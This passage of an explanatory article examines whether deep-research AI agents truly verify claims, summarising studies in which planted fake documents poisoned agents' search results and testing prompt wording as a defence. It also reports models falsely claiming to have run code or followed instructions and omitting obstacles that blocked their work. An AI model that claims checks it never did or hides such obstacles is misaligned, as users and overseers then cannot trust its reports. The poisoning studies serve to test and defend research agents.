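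Microsoft tested Critique after DRACO had become public, and didn't mention in its announcement whether it blocked sites hosting the rubrics. If Researcher found the rubrics, its scores could have risen both with and without Critique, so the effect on the gain from Critique is hard to predict. The comparison with Perplexity is more likely to be skewed, because Microsoft took Perplexity's score from the original paper but ran Researcher later, when the rubrics were already on the web.

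## Telling a research agent to verify, and whether to believe that it did

Many users add a sentence such as "cross-check all important claims" to a research request. The system receives this instruction while it can still search, whereas "Are you sure?" comes after the answer. The instruction might lead the system to open Company A's accounts, or the system might do the same research it would have done anyway and add a line saying it verified the figures.

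### A test with planted documents

In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues tested a verification instruction. They took 100 research tasks and invented a false conclusion for each. One task asks how to model an electric field around a catalyst when the molecule's orientation is uncertain. Its false conclusion is that a made-up command, added to the chemistry program Gaussian in 2024, solves the problem, improves accuracy by at least 17.3% and is already used by 92% of research groups.

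A language model then wrote documents supporting each false conclusion. They looked like papers, news articles, blogs or social media posts and carried the names of institutions with high, medium or low authority. The researchers inserted them into the search results of two open-source research systems, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each running on three models. A report counted as adopting a false conclusion only if it endorsed it, so mentioning the claim and rejecting it did not count.

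No report adopted a false conclusion without planted documents, but an average of 54.7% did when one was planted. Planting more made little difference, with adoption at 61.0% for three documents and 58.3% for five. The documents' position in the search results also had little effect, even when they were at the bottom.

Google's Gemini Deep Research was more sensitive than the open-source systems to the documents' apparent publisher. It adopted the false conclusion in 54% of reports when the sources had high authority, 46% when they had medium authority and 8% when they had low authority. For the open-source systems, adoption fell only from 61.0% with high-authority sources to 46.2% with low-authority ones. The high-authority institutions were also invented, including an "MIT Quantum Simulation Center". Gemini's lower adoption rate for obscure sources is useful, but it offers little protection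 against a false page with an impressive name on it.

The Gemini figures are for three documents per task. With one document, adoption was 27%. Zhu and colleagues couldn't alter Gemini's web results, so they supplied the documents through the feature for a user's own sources and left web search on. Gemini might adopt fewer false conclusions from pages it finds itself, since a system has some reason to trust files that its user provides.

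### An instruction, a second pass, or both

The researchers tried two remedies on DeerFlow, using high-authority documents that looked like papers. One was a general instruction, added to the user's request, to treat retrieved material as unverified and check every claim that affected the conclusion. The system could present such a claim as fact only with support from a primary source or from independent, reliable sources that didn't just repeat one another. Otherwise it had to qualify the claim or leave it out.

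The other remedy was a second pass over the finished report. An agent running on the same model listed the important claims and searched for evidence on each. It kept supported claims, corrected contradicted ones, and qualified or removed the rest. The table shows the share of reports that still adopted the false conclusion. Intern-S1-Pro had the highest share in every row.

| Remedy | Lowest of the three models | Intern-S1-Pro |
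|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 76% |
| Added instruction | 37% | 57% |
| Claim-by-claim second pass | 20% | 58% |
| Both | 15% | 62% |

The instruction takes almost no effort to add and clearly helped, but even with the best-performing model, more than a third of the reports still adopted the false conclusion. This is likely because the planted documents could meet the instruction's criteria. A fake paper that reports its own experiments looks like a primary source, and several fake papers from different institutions look like independent confirmation.

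Using both remedies worked best for two of the models, but for Intern-S1-Pro it worked worse than either one alone. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the second pass, which searched the same collection of real and planted documents, found the false ones again and accepted them. Suppose the instruction had led the system to leave the Gaussian command out of its report. The second pass could then find the fake paper, treat the report's correct advice as contradicted, and change it to match the paper.

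That explanation is plausible, but the difference may be due to chance. Using both remedies together did worse than using either alone by only four or five reports in 100. Elsewhere in the study, a five-point difference between DeerFlow and WebThinker on the same tasks had a p-value of 0.487, so it could easily have arisen by chance. It is safer to conclude that adding the second check to the first didn't help this model.

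### Why models adopted documents they could recognize as false

Before the experiment, five models with search access each judged every planted document misleading. Three of them later wrote the reports, so the same model could reject a document when asked about it and then rely on it during research.

The verdict was unanimous because the researchers selected the documents for it. If any of the five models judged a document to be real, another model rewrote it, and only documents that all five rejected stayed in the collection. The verdict therefore doesn't measure how well models detect false pages in general, but it does rule out the simplest explanation for the adoptions, which is that the models had no way to tell that the documents were false.

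The model had a different task in each situation. During screening, it had to decide whether the claims in a single document were real. During research, it had to solve a catalyst problem, and the document was one of many results that might help. DeepVerifier's results are consistent with this, since its narrow questions exposed more wrong answers than a general request to verify.

Timing also mattered. When the documents appeared in the first search, 40.5% of reports adopted the false conclusion, and when they appeared during later searches, 44.2% did. When they appeared in the last set of results before the system wrote its report, adoption rose to 85.5%. Later searches can turn up evidence against a false page, but a page found in the last search gets no such check. Part of the increase may also arise because documents found early can drop out when the system condenses its notes. Either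 way, a system that verifies its early findings and then adds one last source just before writing skips verification when it is most likely to adopt a false conclusion.

The adoption rates don't show how often research agents are misled on the ordinary web, because the researchers planted the documents and wrote them to be persuasive. They tested the remedies only on DeerFlow, not on ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or Copilot, and measured only whether a report adopted one false conclusion. An instruction that makes a system reject more false claims could also make it reject true ones, and it might do nothing to prevent a misread table or a wrong calculation.

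### Which instructions work better

*DRNOISE* (July 2026), a second experiment, compared different wordings. It has 100 tasks whose answers an agent has to work out from records. One task asks which supplier had a valid safety certificate on a certain date and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. No single document names that supplier, so the agent has to combine a vendor list, certificate dates and delivery records. The researchers then added one document, such as a trade magazine's review, that named the wrong supplier.

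Four of the five models they tested answered 82–96% of the tasks correctly without the false document and 1–26% with it. GPT-5.4 fell from 81.7% to 15.7%, averaged over three runs. The researchers also tried adding three instructions to GPT-5.4's prompt, in a single run that started from 12 correct answers. The last column covers the 81 tasks that GPT-5.4 had solved without the false document.

| Added instruction | Correct answers out of 100 | Switched to the false answer |
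|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 84.0% |
| Make sure the retrieved documents support the answer, and keep searching to confirm it | 28 | 69.1% |
| Don't trust a summary that states the answer; check it against the records and follow the records if they conflict | 67 | 19.8% |
| Cite at least two independent records, not summaries, and follow the records if they conflict | 64 | 21.0% |

The general instruction resembles what most users would write, and it more than doubled the number of correct answers. But an agent can follow it by confirming that its source contains the claim and still be wrong, because the false document supports the false answer.

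The two specific instructions worked far better because they told the agent which evidence to prefer. But the researchers knew the agent would encounter a misleading summary and wrote instructions that gave this away, so they present the results as proof that GPT-5.4 could recover, not as a fair test of a defense. A user rarely knows what will go wrong. But a user who asks about Company A does know that companies publish accounts, and can tell the system to take growth rates from them even when an article disagrees. This wouldn't help if the accounts were forged.

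A vague warning may achieve even less. *SafeSearch* (2025) added a reminder about unreliable websites to a search agent's prompt and found it "largely ineffective". It also tested a separate model that filtered the search results before the agent received them. Most of the pages this model caught were not very well disguised.

### Stopping too soon

In *DRNOISE*, GPT-5.4 answered 91 of the 100 tasks correctly when it received every record at once, along with the false document. When it had to search for the records, the false document seemed to make it stop early. It made 7.1 searches per task on average without the document and 4.5 with it, and the share of runs that found a complete set of records fell from 45% to 16%.

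The researchers describe this with a simple model. Suppose that disproving the false answer takes m steps, and that before each step the agent stops with probability s. If every search succeeds, the chance that it gets through all the steps is:

> (1 − s)^m

An instruction to keep searching can help by making the agent less likely to stop early. If a task takes four steps and the agent has a 20% chance of stopping before each one, it finishes 41% of the time. Reducing that chance to 10% raises the completion rate to 66%.

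Searches can also fail. If each one makes progress with probability p, the chance of finishing, even with no limit on searches, is:

> [(1 − s)p / (s + (1 − s)p)]^m

With the same four steps, a 20% chance of stopping and searches that succeed half the time, this is about 20%. A larger search budget doesn't solve the problem, because an agent that treats its answer as final won't use the extra searches. These probabilities are illustrative, since the researchers didn't measure s or p for any real agent. They also found failures that the stopping model leaves out. In two runs they examined closely, GPT-5.4 gave the false answer after its searches had returned evidence against it.

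### What "I verified this" is worth

A report might state that the system checked the 37% growth rate against Company A's accounts. The model produces this claim about its own research in the same way as the rest of the text. Analysts' reports often contain such assurances, so a model can write one whether or not it opened the accounts.

Even an honest assurance that a claim was verified helps a reader only if right claims receive it at a higher rate than wrong ones. Suppose a report has 90 right claims and 10 wrong ones. If it marks 81 of the right claims and nine of the wrong ones as verified, 90% of the marked claims are right, the same as in the whole report. If it marks 81 right claims but only three wrong ones, about 96% of the marked claims are right. No published test appears to have measured this for the "verified" statements in deep-research reports.

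Good evidence shows that models sometimes describe work they didn't do. In April 2025, the research organization Transluce tested an early version of OpenAI's o3 that had no tools. The model often claimed to have run code anyway, in one case on a laptop outside ChatGPT, and defended its claims when questioned. One possible explanation Transluce gave is that o3 didn't keep its private reasoning from earlier turns. When a user asked how it had reached an answer, it no longer had access to that reasoning and could invent a plausible account.

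Telling a model to be careful doesn't prevent it from falsely claiming that it followed instructions. Halstead and Westover told o3-mini that accuracy really mattered and that it had to carry out an algorithm exactly as written. It claimed to have done so when it hadn't. They suggest that OpenAI's training method may have caused this, but also list other explanations.

People disagree about whether such statements are lies, though the model's motive makes no difference to someone deciding whether to trust a growth rate. In one conversation, o3 implied that it had needed a weekend to read documents that took it 36 seconds. It had nothing to gain from that, so it was more likely imitating what a person would write after the same task. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* notes that models rarely write down an intention to lie before making a false statement, and that self-serving falsehoods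 without any stated intention are more common.

Newer models make fewer false claims of this kind. For its August 2025 GPT-5 system card, OpenAI removed the images from questions about charts. o3 still answered confidently 87% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5's reasoning model. A research agent makes a similar error when a page fails to load and it reports on the page anyway. In a sample representing ordinary ChatGPT use, OpenAI also flagged 4.8% of o3's responses as deceptive, compared with 2.1% for the newer model.

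Omissions can mislead just as much. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in OpenAI's Codex substantially reduced these omissions. The tests didn't cover deep research, but the same omission would matter there. If the system couldn't open Company A's accounts and used a news article instead without saying so, every sentence in its report could be accurate and the reader would still misjudge how well it had checked the figure.

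### Confident answers and the people who read them

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact has looked at whether chatbots' confidence is justified. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, its staff asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks and graded the answers for factual accuracy, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* explains that transparency includes whether a model communicates uncertainty and acknowledges its limits, and that timeliness includes whether it recognizes that its knowledge may be out of date.

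Full Fact found that many of the chatbots' answers were accurate, and that no chatbot repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive political questions. But chatbots sometimes presented old information as current, and several gave one rule for the whole United Kingdom when the rules differ between its four nations. A reader could not have spotted either problem from the tone of the answer.

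An earlier trial shows how a link can add to false confidence. Over five months from February 2026, Full Fact asked several Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT about claims it was about to fact-check, and recorded 39 major errors. One Gemini model correctly answered that there were no reports of Prince William challenging London's mayor over the city's priorities. It then falsely added that the King had intervened in London's affairs, with links to fake news articles as evidence.

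Some answers improved after Full Fact published its articles, which the models could then find, but others didn't. In one case, Grok withdrew a quotation it had falsely attributed to New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, but made a new mistake by denying that he was the mayor.

OpenAI and Google objected to the trial because Full Fact used their developer channels rather than their consumer apps. Google added that the Gemini models were out of date and that its website consistently debunked the same claims when Google retested them. These are fair objections to using the 39 errors as a measure of today's products. Many of the questions also concerned images and videos, which play a small part in most research reports.

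*When Should I Trust This?* (Augenstein, 2026) tested confidence indicators and source indicators in an experiment with 5,151 people, using answers about gardening, mathematics and medicine. Both indicators changed people's first impressions, but the effects disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was correct. In interviews and a survey for the same project, people understood AI confidence in very different ways, and they valued sources but worried about the effort of checking them. The experiment didn't test the word "verified", but that word probably has some influence too.

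Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* describes a study by the Open Data Institute, which warns that people follow bad advice from automated systems because they overlook signs that something is wrong or assume the system knows better than they do.

### What to inspect instead

The log of a research run is better evidence of what the model did than the model's own description, as long as the surrounding software created the log. If the model did check Company A's accounts, the log should contain a search that could have found them and an action that opened them. Readers can look for this evidence in ChatGPT's research history and OpenAI's developer logs, but other products may show less.

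| What a reader can inspect | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Logged searches | Whether the system looked for Company A's accounts or only for "37% growth" | Whether it read the results |
| Opened pages | Whether it retrieved the accounts rather than relying on a search snippet | Whether it took the right number from them |
| Quoted passages | Which line is supposed to support the claim | Whether nearby text changes the meaning |

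One useful check is whether the system opened the pages it cited, since the models in Singha Roy and colleagues' study often hadn't. If an action is missing from a complete log, that can show the claimed check never happened, but a recorded action proves much less. In all 100 *DRNOISE* runs with the false document, GPT-5.4 also retrieved at least one record that supported the correct answer, yet it got most of the answers wrong.

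A log can mislead when the search tool returns only part of what it found. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) describes a search that matched 4,772 archive documents but listed only the first 20. An AI assistant then answered that the archive had exactly 20. Three models that checked the answer rejected it when the search output included a clear notice that thousands of matches had been left out. Without such a notice, a person reading the log would have no evidence that the answer was wrong either.

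Quoted passages are usually the quickest to check. A user can ask the system to quote the exact sentence or table row behind each important figure, then search for it on the linked page. The model may still invent a quotation, but the search won't find it. The user should also confirm what the number measures and read the text around it.
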